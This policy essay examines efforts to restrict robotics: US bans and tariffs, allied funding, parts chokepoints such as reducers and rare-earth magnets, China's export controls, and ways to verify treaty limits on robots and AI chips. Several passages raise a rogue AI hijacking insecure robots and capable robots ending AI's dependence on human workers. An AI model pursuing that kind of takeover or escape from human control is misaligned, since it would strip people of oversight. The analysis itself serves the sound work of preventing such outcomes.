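Trump put tariffs on drones in August 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Sets New Drone Section 232 Tariffs* reports that the tariff is at most 15% on qualifying drones from the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that firms building drone factories in the United States can import products and equipment duty-free during construction. A similar exemption would be harder to design for factory robots, because most buyers are factories. If every new plant could claim it, the tariff would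 fall mainly on existing plants that wanted to modernise.

Politics may have mattered as much as economics. The decision came a week before elections in which the cost of living was a leading issue, and Trump had also just postponed tariffs on wind turbines. The government chose to wait even though it had formally declared the imports a threat. A tariff would have been the closest the United States had come to slowing industrial robotics.

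### Congress, Unitree and the missing strategy

Congress has so far focused mostly on what the government itself buys. A law passed in December 2023 stopped federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, and the GUARD Act would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China. The House of Representatives passed the act on 22 July 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, but it can become law only if the Senate agrees to the same text. *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026), which reports the House vote, says the act would probably have little practical effect because existing rules already limit what the Pentagon can buy. The act would not restrict private companies, and it exempts robots permanently installed in factories.

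In May 2025, Republican and Democratic members of the House committee on China asked the administration to investigate the humanoid maker Unitree's links to the Chinese army. The July 2026 ban does not name Unitree, but it keeps the company's new models out of the American market unless the Pentagon exempts them. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes the ban as part of a wider shift from blocking particular suppliers to blocking whole categories of foreign products.

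The drone ban suggests how such a rule can soften. The drone entry on the FCC's current list has changed four times in seven months and now exempts toy drones, drones cleared for military use and drones with enough American parts (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, 2026). *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the commission extended some of these exceptions to 2028 while it considered a new ban on foreign military-grade drones.

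In March 2025 A3, the trade association for American robot makers, called for a national robotics strategy with tax incentives and a federal office to run it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named robotics as an important technology and promised to look into its supply chains. Congress left a proposed national robotics commission out of the defence bill it passed that December. Officials were reportedly considering an executive order on robotics for 2026 at the time. None of these plans would have capped the number of robots.

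Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but their leaders do not appear to have set out a position on robots since the election. The clearest proposal on their side came in October 2025, when Senator Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, suggested a "robot tax" on large companies to help workers who lose their jobs. The tax would slow robotics somewhat, for the same reason that China's employment guidelines might. Democrats have also joined Republicans in opposing Chinese robots, so the new majorities could easily both tax American robots and keep out Chinese ones.

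### Japan, South Korea and the European Union

American allies are trying to catch up by spending. South Korea's main effort is the K-Humanoid Alliance, which its industry ministry launched in April 2025 with about 40 companies and universities. The government and companies plan to invest more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) by 2030. The members want to develop a shared AI model for robots by 2028, along with light humanoids that can carry 20 kilograms. They also want to make South Korea a world leader by 2030.

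Japan's industry ministry planned to spend about ¥387 billion ($2.5 billion) in the year from April 2026 on domestic AI models, data and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and machinery. Japan makes many of the world's best robot arms, and the ministry hopes that Japanese software will keep them competitive. Robot makers will get only part of the money, because it also funds other AI work.

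The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 draws about €1 billion from existing EU programmes to get companies and public services to use more AI. Robotics is one of roughly ten sectors it covers. The EU also has the strictest product rules of the three. Its 2023 machinery regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that learn as they operate, which could delay a new robot by months.

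All three programmes are much smaller than China's. The $20 billion in Chinese subsidies that Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite is nearly 30 times the Korean figure, although the two cover different periods and the Korean total includes private money. A government that feels so far behind is unlikely to accept a limit on robotics voluntarily.

The American ban also creates problems for these allies, because it covers South Korean humanoids as well as Chinese ones. In a trading bloc like the one Davidson describes, the United States and its allies could share the work of keeping up with China. For mobile robots, Washington is instead pressing allied companies to move to America. The trade talks could produce easier terms for allies, as the drone tariffs did, but they concern different machines and would not by themselves change the FCC's rule.

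### What the United States fears

American officials said they banned foreign robots because the foreign supply was unreliable and the robots could be hacked. They warned that "malign actors" could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans. They did not argue that AI itself might take over the robots, or that society should go on needing human workers. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* quotes them as expecting to depend more and more on robots, for purposes including manufacturing and "US military dominance." They wanted those robots to come from American suppliers.

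Still, the hijacking they describe is close to what Vermeer and colleagues fear. K&L Gates lists the incidents behind the decision. In early 2026 a flaw let outsiders reach the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots, reportedly up to 7,000. In September 2025 an attack reported to affect Unitree's robots let an intruder take over one machine and use it to look for others nearby. Officials worried that such an attack could spread by itself and create a "humanoid botnet". A rogue AI could exploit the same flaws as a foreign spy, so fixing them would protect against both.

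The ban does not require anyone to fix these flaws, however. A humanoid built in Ohio from American parts can have the same flaw and fall outside the ban. At first the ban also threatened to leave robots less secure, because the FCC's rules would have blocked even security patches for foreign robots approved before July. The commission had to suspend that rule the same day, until at least January 2029.

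The United States now has a legal definition of a networked mobile robot and can block a model before it is sold. To improve safety, a regulator could review every robot before sale, wherever it was made, and require independent tests for remote takeover and a reliable way to shut the machine down. Congress would probably have to pass a law first, because the Federal Communications Commission can add to the Covered List only when national security agencies tell it to.

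The definition would also need to change. It covers only robots with a network connection, which makes sense if the fear is that someone in Beijing will send them orders. But it would exclude a humanoid with a powerful AI on board and no connection. Vermeer and colleagues consider powerful onboard AI dangerous, and nobody could switch such a robot off remotely.

Even a better FCC approval process would do little to keep AI dependent on people, because the FCC approves robot models without counting how many machines are built. Section 232 allows quotas only on imports, so American factories could build the robots that quotas kept out.

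The United States has at least shown that it will accept fewer robots for a while when it sees a security threat. It did so with humanoids, which its economy barely uses, but held back from restricting the robot arms and machine tools that its factories need. States that gave up weapons unilaterally also mostly chose ones they had little use for. The humanoid ban was easier to accept because foreign companies bore much of the cost and American companies stood to gain. A safety limit would also restrict American companies, which would have strong reasons to oppose it.

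## Who controls the parts that robots need

The American ban on foreign robots limits what companies may sell in the United States, but it cannot stop China from building robots for itself. To slow another country's robots, a government would need to control a chokepoint, meaning a part, material or machine that has few suppliers and is hard to replace. China dominates production of the magnets in robot motors, the American company Nvidia designs widely used robot chips, and Japanese and European firms make the most precise factory machines. China and the United States could therefore each delay the other's robots by withholding parts, but this would not limit their own.

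### Inside a robot's joint

The motor in a robot's joint spins fast but with little torque (turning force), so a reducer, a precision gear unit, lowers the speed and raises the torque. A 50-to-1 reducer converts 3,000 turns a minute at one newton-metre into 60 turns a minute at almost 50 newton-metres. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and a driver controls the current to the motor. Together, the motor, reducer, encoder and driver form an actuator. Actuators account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

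Joints that carry weight, such as those in the thighs, often have planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one. Elbows often have cycloidal reducers, in which a disc wobbles around inside a ring of pins. Strain wave reducers, or harmonic drives, suit wrists and other tight spaces. Inside one, an oval plug turns within a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses the cup's teeth into those of a rigid ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, so the joint turns 100 times slower than the motor.

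The gear teeth have to fit very closely. If a shoulder gear had a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away could be more than a millimetre off, enough to miss a small connector.

Some humanoids also use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers around a central screw share the load. The industry analysis site humanoid.guide (2026) estimates that these screws make up about 20% of the cost of parts, more than any other component.

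### How many humanoids today's supply could build

Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world could make each year if every existing parts supplier sold only to humanoid makers. For example, the world produces about three million planetary reducers a year, and the typical robot in their calculation needs six, so the supply of reducers would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year.

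| Part | Humanoids a year that world supply could support | Multiple of 2025 humanoid output |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 31 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 31 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 63 |
| Torque sensors, and precise encoders | 1.25 million | 78 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 94 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 284 |

The real limits are lower, because the makers of robot arms and other machines need many of the same parts. The limits also depend on the robot's design. Harmonic Drive Systems, a Japanese reducer maker, counts about 12 powered joints in a pair of arms, at least eight in the legs and about 15 in a five-fingered hand, according to Humanoid Alpha's *Harmonic Drive Systems*. A robot with two such hands would need at least 50 reducers, while Denain and Rivière's robot has about 22. If dexterous hands tripled the number of strain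 wave reducers in each robot, today's supply would be enough for about 330,000 robots instead of a million. Simple grippers may be enough for warehouse robots.

Parts are not holding back humanoid production yet. Calypso Research's *Humanoid Robotics* estimates that even under its optimistic near-term forecast, humanoid makers would use only about 40% of the world's capacity to make strain wave gears. But if humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 256,000 in 2027 and a million in 2028. Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to at least double by 2028, which would raise the lowest limit on humanoid output to about a million, so supply would barely keep up.

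Reducer production is much easier to expand than chip production. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of advanced chips, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese reducer makers also accept low profits, and they are close to their suppliers and customers, so they can improve designs quickly. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold if demand suddenly soared.

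That growth would depend on the machines that cut and grind the parts. humanoid.guide forecasts that a shortage of thread-grinding capacity, which is needed to make roller screws, will last through 2027 or 2028.

### The main suppliers

Japan has long led in precision reducers. The Japanese company Nabtesco claims about 60% of world sales of reducers for the main joints of medium and large robot arms. TrendForce's *Promising Future for Humanoid Robots Spurs Growth in Reducer Industry* reports that Japanese firms also hold most of the market for strain wave reducers, while many smaller firms share the market for planetary reducers. But China is catching up. The Chinese company Leaderdrive, founded in 2011, has 30% to 40% of the Chinese market for strain wave reducers and supplies AgiBot and UBTech, according to humanoid.guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts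 shares*.

The most precise machine tools come mainly from Japan, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A distributor's analyst quoted by Sun says these countries generally supply the upper end of the market, while American and Taiwanese makers supply the lower end. China makes roughly a third of all machine tools by value, but a much smaller share of the precise ones. American imports of gear-making machines rose 77% in the first nine months of 2026.

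The last column of the table gives rough judgements of how long a large country would need to replace the foreign suppliers if they cut it off.

| Chokepoint | Main suppliers | Market share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems, Nabtesco and Sumitomo (Japan); Leaderdrive and Shuanghuan (China) | Nabtesco about 60% for larger arms, by its own count | 1–3 years |
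| Roller screws | Rollvis (Switzerland); Schaeffler's Ewellix and Bosch Rexroth (Germany); newer Chinese makers | No reliable world figure | 2–4 years |
| Rare-earth magnets | JL Mag and many others (China); Shin-Etsu and Proterial (Japan) | China over 90% | 3–10 years |
| Onboard AI chips | Nvidia (United States), with its newest chips made in Taiwan | No reliable figure for robots | 1–2 years for slower chips, far longer for equal ones |
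| High-end machine tools | Makino and Okuma (Japan); DMG Mori (Germany and Japan); Reishauer (Switzerland) | No reliable figure for the precise machines | 5–10 years |

Replacing a magnet supplier takes a long time because the new one needs a mine, a refinery and a magnet factory. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60%.

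### China's rare-earth controls

The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, one of the 17 metals called rare earths. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnets stay strong when a motor gets hot. A humanoid contains up to 4.5 kilograms of these magnets, and China makes more than 90% of the world's supply, according to *Every humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilos of rare earth magnets* (Mark, 2026), an article that promotes an American rare-earth company.

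In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Within weeks, Elon Musk told investors that the resulting shortage was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets. China then issued more licences, and exports of these materials recovered over the summer. Musk's remark does not show how many fewer robots Tesla built because of the controls. The company was making very few at the time and was still changing the design.

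China announced much broader controls that October. They added five more elements and covered foreign products containing even a trace of Chinese rare earths (Baskaran, 2025, *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*). A Japanese motor sold to an American robot maker could have needed Beijing's permission.

After Xi and Trump met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). But the April 2025 licensing rules, which cover dysprosium and terbium, are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The suspension therefore helps robot makers less than it seems to.

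China has separately suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. The suspension lasts until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China still bans all exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military.

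### China's new controls on robots

China threatened to retaliate when the United States banned new foreign robots in July 2026. *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (Stan, 2026) lists rare earths and access to the Chinese market for Tesla and Nvidia among China's possible means of retaliation. On 30 November the Chinese government announced export controls on robots themselves, which take effect on 29 December. It gave national security as the reason and did not describe the rules as retaliation.

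Exporters will need a licence for a legged robot that meets any one of several criteria, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with its battery, running at 20 kilometres an hour or climbing 30 centimetres. These criteria mostly apply to large robot dogs. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can join together into a controlled machine, so China can still export most humanoids freely.

The rules also cover complete joints that produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque, enough to hold up 20 kilograms at a distance of one metre, and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of their own weight. Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) relays a warning that this could set back Optimus, which uses many Chinese parts. But the official text covers only joints specially designed for robots under export control, which appears to exclude joints made for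 a two-legged humanoid.

The controls on software and know-how are much broader because they apply to every kind of legged robot. They cover operating systems, simulators, systems for training robot models, and technology for dexterous hands and for robots that work in groups. Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, notes an exemption for motion control used in basic research. A Chinese company could therefore sell an American customer a humanoid, but would need permission to teach the customer how to design the robot's hands. These controls would make it harder for a country that had slowed its own robotics to catch up by copying China.

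### What chip controls have done to Chinese robots

American chip controls have had no visible effect on how many robots China builds. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese humanoid production has multiplied since. The controls mainly target powerful data-centre chips, while robots carry smaller ones to interpret camera images and plan movements.

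The United States has also changed its rules for data-centre chips. In January 2026 it allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). In November it moved to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres abroad (Wright, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, 2026). Such limits may have made Chinese robot software worse, but the effect is hard to measure. It is probably modest so far, because robot models need far less computing power to train than leading AI models.

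Nvidia's Jetson chips, which many developers put inside robots, are a more direct chokepoint. American officials are considering limits on them but have not decided which models to cover, if any, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). A Chinese robot maker that lost access would have to rewrite software, adapt its AI models and retest everything, perhaps on slower Chinese chips. A slower chip might hardly matter to a robot that carries boxes, but it could be a problem for one that has to react quickly to catch a slipping part.

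A company could also get around limits on onboard chips by moving more of a robot's AI model to a data centre, though this would add some delay and require a permanent radio link.

### Could a supplier enforce a limit?

If Japan and Europe stopped selling reducers to China now, China could probably still make almost as many humanoids. It expects to build about 100,000 in 2026, which would take only a fifth of the world's planetary and cycloidal reducers. Chinese factories could probably supply that many reducers if the government gave humanoids priority over robot arms, though some robots might be less precise or wear out sooner.

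China could do more harm to American robot makers, who are few and buy many of their parts in China. Modern Robotics cites a second-hand estimate from Morgan Stanley that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 in 2025 if bought from China and $58,000 if bought elsewhere. If actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a robot's parts, replacing the Chinese ones would raise the total cost of parts by roughly 65% to 100%. Many humanoid makers could not survive such an increase, because few of today's robots earn back their present price.

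On Binder's assumptions, a robot that replaced people around the clock would save about $5,000 a week, so it would earn back an extra $36,000 in about seven weeks. Higher prices would therefore hold back today's weak robots, which worry few people, but barely slow capable robots that might end AI's reliance on human labour. Only an outright shortage of parts would slow those robots much.

A shortage would be hard to maintain, because a country that expected a cut-off could buy years of supplies in advance. At 4.5 kilograms each, a million humanoids need 4,500 tonnes of magnets, which would fit in one warehouse, and a million onboard chips would take up even less space. The country could also divert magnets from other industries. The 100,000 humanoids that China expects to make in 2026 need at most 450 tonnes, well under 1% of world production, and most of the rest goes into products such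 as cars, wind turbines and electronics.

Machine tools last for many years, so cutting off the supply would leave a country's present output almost unchanged but make it harder to build new gear factories. That might suit governments that wanted to freeze robot production at its current level. It would also hurt many other industries, including aircraft and power generation.

### Why each use weakens the lever

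China and the United States would both lose from a fight over parts. China's magnet makers would lose customers, and so would Nvidia if Washington restricted its robot chips. The American robot ban already shows how a country can hurt its own industry. IDC estimates that the ban could cut American humanoid revenue by 58%, according to Ganglani (2026) in *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*.

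A cut-off also gives the affected country a reason to pay for a substitute. Before 2025, American magnet factories competed with cheaper Chinese ones for customers who saw little risk in buying from China. After China began requiring export licences in April 2025, the Pentagon invested in the American company MP Materials, which plans to raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, starting in 2028. That would be enough for more than two million humanoids if no other industry needed the magnets. The company would still need dysprosium and terbium, which remain scarce outside China.

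Even the fear of a cut-off can have this effect. In June 2026 Unitree and Nvidia presented a humanoid with a Chinese body and an American chip. *Unitree, Nvidia expose humanoid robotics' biggest question* (Li, 2026) describes the argument this set off in China over who controls the robot's body and its AI brain. *Balancing robot brawn with robot brains* (闫, 2026), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, called the partnership a wake-up call.

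A supplier therefore gets the most from a chokepoint by threatening to use it. If the rival needs three years to replace the part, a cut-off delays it by at most three years, and the supplier can't use the same chokepoint again. Three years could be valuable if safety researchers used them well. But the rival would then have its own supply chain, and the cut-off would probably make it less willing to negotiate limits.

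### What a suppliers' agreement would need

Chokepoints could help enforce mutual limits on robotics if each side depended on the other. Suppose China and the United States each agreed to make no more than 100,000 humanoids a year. If China cheated, it would lose American chips and Japanese and European machine tools. If the United States cheated, it would lose Chinese magnets and joints. Losing these supplies would also make it harder to build the forbidden robots. This arrangement would work only while both sides remained dependent. Each would therefore have to accept a weakness that its military leaders would want to remove.

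The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a useful precedent. Several countries formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and China joined in 2004. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods and tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that a buyer can't simply go to the next supplier. A similar group for robots would need at least four things:

- **The right members.** China, Japan, Germany, Switzerland, the United States and South Korea would all have to take part. So would Taiwan's chip makers, although China does not recognise Taiwan's government.
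- **Limits at home.** Each member would have to restrict sales to its own robot makers as well as exports. Otherwise the group would only protect its members' industries.
- **A fair division of losses.** If Japanese reducer makers gave up sales while Chinese ones kept expanding, Japan would soon lose its chokepoint and its reason to stay.
- **A way to trace parts.** Members would need to know whether a reducer sold for a welding arm had ended up in a humanoid.

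A single supplier that breaks an embargo can do a lot of damage. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled equipment for shaping submarine propellers. Their governments had agreed to a Western embargo on such equipment, but the companies evaded it by giving false descriptions of the goods.

China coordinated slightly with other countries on its latest export controls. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that China notified countries it regularly holds export-control talks with before announcing the rules, and promised to approve applications that met its requirements. Officials could use those talks to compare lists of sensitive robot parts, which would be a much smaller commitment than limiting production.

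Reducers might be the best parts for such a group to limit, because every capable humanoid needs many of them and they are harder than magnets to divert from other products. But they are among the easiest parts for a determined country to learn to make. Advanced chips are much harder to copy, and a limit that covered data-centre chips as well as onboard chips would also restrict the AI that might one day run the robots.

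## Whether limits on robots could be verified

Countries that agreed to limit robots could probably count the machines leaving known factories, but they would struggle to find a factory that one of them had hidden. AI chips are easier to track, because few companies can make them and large data centres are easy to see. But a hidden robot factory might do less damage than a hidden data centre, because each robot has to be built, while a dangerous AI model trained in secret can be copied in minutes.

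### Robots compared with AI chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals for checking and enforcing AI agreements. The table's figures for chips come from that paper.

| | AI chips | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One company makes almost all the advanced processors, and three make the fast memory they need | China alone has more than 140 humanoid makers |
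| Visibility from above | Cooling equipment gives away large data centres | A robot factory looks like any other assembly plant |
| Power use | About 10 megawatts for 10,000 top chips in one place | Modest, and spread over many buildings |
| Civilian uses | Many, but mostly inside data centres | Factories, warehouses, hospitals and homes |
| Ease of counting | Public sources identify the owners of 78% of leading AI chips | Firms can sell bodies, arms and hands separately |
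| What new software can change | A chip that runs a permitted model can train a forbidden one | A robot that unloads lorries can load shells |

Software complicates verification for both chips and robots, but an inspector can watch chips in their racks, while a mobile robot may be in a different building every day.

### How governments would check limits on AI

Compute governance means controlling AI through the chips it needs. Governments would register each new chip at the factory and track it to a known data centre, where inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips would work better than searching for secret data centres.

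Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to find out:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a check that requires no access to secret code. Engineers would arrange chips in groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. An outside link might carry one megabit a second instead of 400 gigabits, 400,000 times slower. Text answers would still get through, but training a large model across many groups would take far too long. An inspector could check the arrangement by looking at the cables and switches.

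If nothing else worked, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to switch off their chips while inspectors checked that they stayed off. The paper cites American meat plants as a precedent, since they can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present.

Much of the technology needed for technical checks does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could evade these checks until engineers make substantial progress, though whistleblower schemes and interviews could start sooner.

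Small hidden data centres are an even harder problem. In the one satellite test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 top chips uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Yet the draft treaty would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 of these. Enforcing that limit would depend almost entirely on the chip register, and many chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million may be impossible to trace to an owner.

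Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty began, or keep inspectors out of military data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that monitoring declared chips can't stop a country from developing better methods in a small secret data centre and using them there. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. At those rates, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 after seven months to two years. Checks on AI could therefore fail within a few years unless governments also restricted research.

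### A hidden robot factory

Suppose a treaty banned humanoids and one country secretly built a plant to make 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots a year for each square foot of floor:

10,000 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 111,000 square feet

A plant making 10,000 robots a year would occupy a square building about 100 metres on each side, about an eighth of the size of Xiaomi's phone plant in Changping. Each robot uses 20 to 40 reducers, a type of gear unit, so the plant would need 200,000 to 400,000 a year. That is roughly 1% to 2% of the 17 million or so made worldwide each year.

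The estimated floor area could be far too low. The figure of 0.09 robots per square foot a year is based on the American company Agility, which hopes to make 10,000 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. Denain and Rivière assume it will manage 60% of that, but it now makes only 150 to 500 a year. At that rate, the hidden plant would need between 1.4 million and 4.7 million square feet, which would be much harder to hide. However, car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so an experienced robot maker might well reach 0.09.

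A single plant like this would matter little militarily at first. If each robot did one worker's job, a year's output of 10,000 could staff two and a half weapons factories the size of the one Anduril is building in Ohio. That would help a country short of workers, but it would add less than 0.01% to China's factory workforce. As soldiers, 10,000 humanoids would be few compared with the millions of attack drones Ukraine makes each year.

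If the country doubled its secret production every year, it would have about 310,000 humanoids after five years. But by then production would need 1.8 million square feet of floor space and between 19% and 38% of the reducers the world makes today. That would be very hard to hide unless the country also made reducers in secret.

A treaty meant to keep AI dependent on people would need much stricter checks than one meant only to preserve the military balance, which could still work if a few robot factories stayed hidden. Cotra thinks the number of people AI needs could one day fall to thousands or hundreds, and 10,000 capable robots might then be enough to replace them.

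### Declarations and counts of parts

An agreement would probably begin with each government declaring its robot factories, their output and where the robots went. Inspectors could compare these declarations with sales, tax and trade records. This would catch careless mistakes and clumsy lies, but a government could leave a secret factory out of its declaration.

Syria shows how long an incomplete declaration can remain unresolved. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, which required it to declare its chemical weapons. Over the next 11 years, inspectors found numerous gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration, according to *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) from the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the convention. After the Assad government fell, OPCW inspectors made many visits to undeclared sites and interviewed former officials.

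Counting parts would make it harder to leave a factory off the list. If makers of reducers (gear units) reported every sale, inspectors could look for reducers that never turned up in a declared robot. But the count would have to be very accurate. If inspectors lost track of just 5% of the world's reducers, that would be enough for 21,000 to 42,000 humanoids a year. A country could also make its own reducers or take them out of old robot arms.

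Magnets would be a worse guide, because humanoids use so little of the world's supply.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about tracking robots in ordinary use. They suggest that countries monitor how robots and their parts are made and distributed, using financial data and occasional inspections. They rate this as highly feasible and think it could be ready in one to two years. Companies that use robots to make money have to use them widely, so a large change in the economy would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart propose this mainly as an early warning of automation, and concede that secret robot programmes would be harder to monitor.

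### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a precedent for checking a factory without going inside. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a class of missiles, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. It assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, a closed city.

*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the plant's exits day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter. They weighed and measured any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile, and used X-rays to see the missile inside. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres. Eight times a year, they could also choose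 a missile at random and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Utah, though without the X-rays.

When the Americans declared the X-ray machine ready, the Soviet authorities objected to how it would operate (The Moscow Times, 2015). A robot maker would probably have similar worries about a machine that could reveal the design of its robots' joints.

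Inspectors at a robot factory's gates could count the humanoids leaving and X-ray crates for hands or powerful computers. They would not need to see the production line, which would protect many trade secrets. Covering 140 Chinese makers with one plant each would take 4,200 people, at 30 inspectors per plant. But AgiBot and Unitree ship about three-quarters of the world's humanoids, so a few hundred inspectors could cover most production.

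Inspectors could also record a serial number for each robot. Under the later START treaty, every SS-25 missile leaving Votkinsk carried a unique identifier that American monitors wrote down, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. China's draft humanoid standards already propose such identifiers. A robot with no number or a duplicate number would be good evidence of cheating.

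Inspectors at one factory's gate cannot see what other factories make. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors monitored the gate of a Russian missile plant at Votkinsk until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, made by a different manufacturer, and left the treaty in 2019.

### Random visits and the number of robots

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on occasional visits, because thousands of ordinary companies make chemicals that could also be used for weapons. Britain received five inspections in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Three were at plants making common organic chemicals, and 66 British organisations had declared such production. At that rate, each would be visited about once every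 22 years on average.

The OPCW planned only 210 industry inspections worldwide for 2026, down from 241 each year before the pandemic. India (2025) urged it to return to 241 in 2027. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site they suspect, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. A government may hesitate because it would have to accuse another country openly and might find nothing.

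Vermeer and colleagues doubt that inspections could keep up with the number of robots. They have good reason to worry, but inspectors would not need to check every machine. If a share *f* of robots breaks the rules and inspectors examine *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

If 1% of the robots break the rules, about 300 random checks give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is true whether the country has 100,000 robots or ten million. If only one robot in 1,000 breaks the rules, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance, which is still manageable.

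This works only if inspectors can choose from all the robots and recognise a violation. A government could keep its forbidden robots on military bases and show inspectors the rest. RAND's concern is therefore most serious for robots that inspectors can't reach or whose software they can't examine.

Companies would probably resist such access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI agreements face a similar problem, since each added check may reveal valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about cheating. An inspector who copied a robot company's control software to look for forbidden abilities would also have a copy of its most valuable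 product.

### Satellites, electricity and informers

Satellites could spot a very large new factory during construction, without any government's permission. But from above, a humanoid plant would look much like a car plant. A 100-metre building would be even harder to pick out among thousands of warehouses.

Electricity records would help even less. A data centre draws steady, heavy power day and night, yet Koopmanschap and Barten find that even a 10-megawatt one is hard to tell from a paper mill or smelter by its power use alone. A robot assembly plant would probably use less power and have no distinctive pattern. Satellites and power data are therefore most useful for choosing which sites to inspect.

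Workers may be a better source of evidence. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its 70,000-square-foot plant, so a hidden factory with the same staffing ratio would need about 800 workers. Any of them could tell a foreign government what they were making, though Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower schemes depend on how many people know and how loyal they are. If robots took over the production line, this method would become less reliable because fewer people would know about the factory. Governments would also need it most then, because robots would be able to build more robots.

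### Signed software and remote shut-off

Inspectors could count every robot correctly and still miss a change in what the robots can do. One defence is to build robots that run only programs with a valid digital signature, which the maker adds to each approved program using a secret key. This would stop many hackers from installing their own software, but not a government that had the key or a company that replaced the robot's computer.

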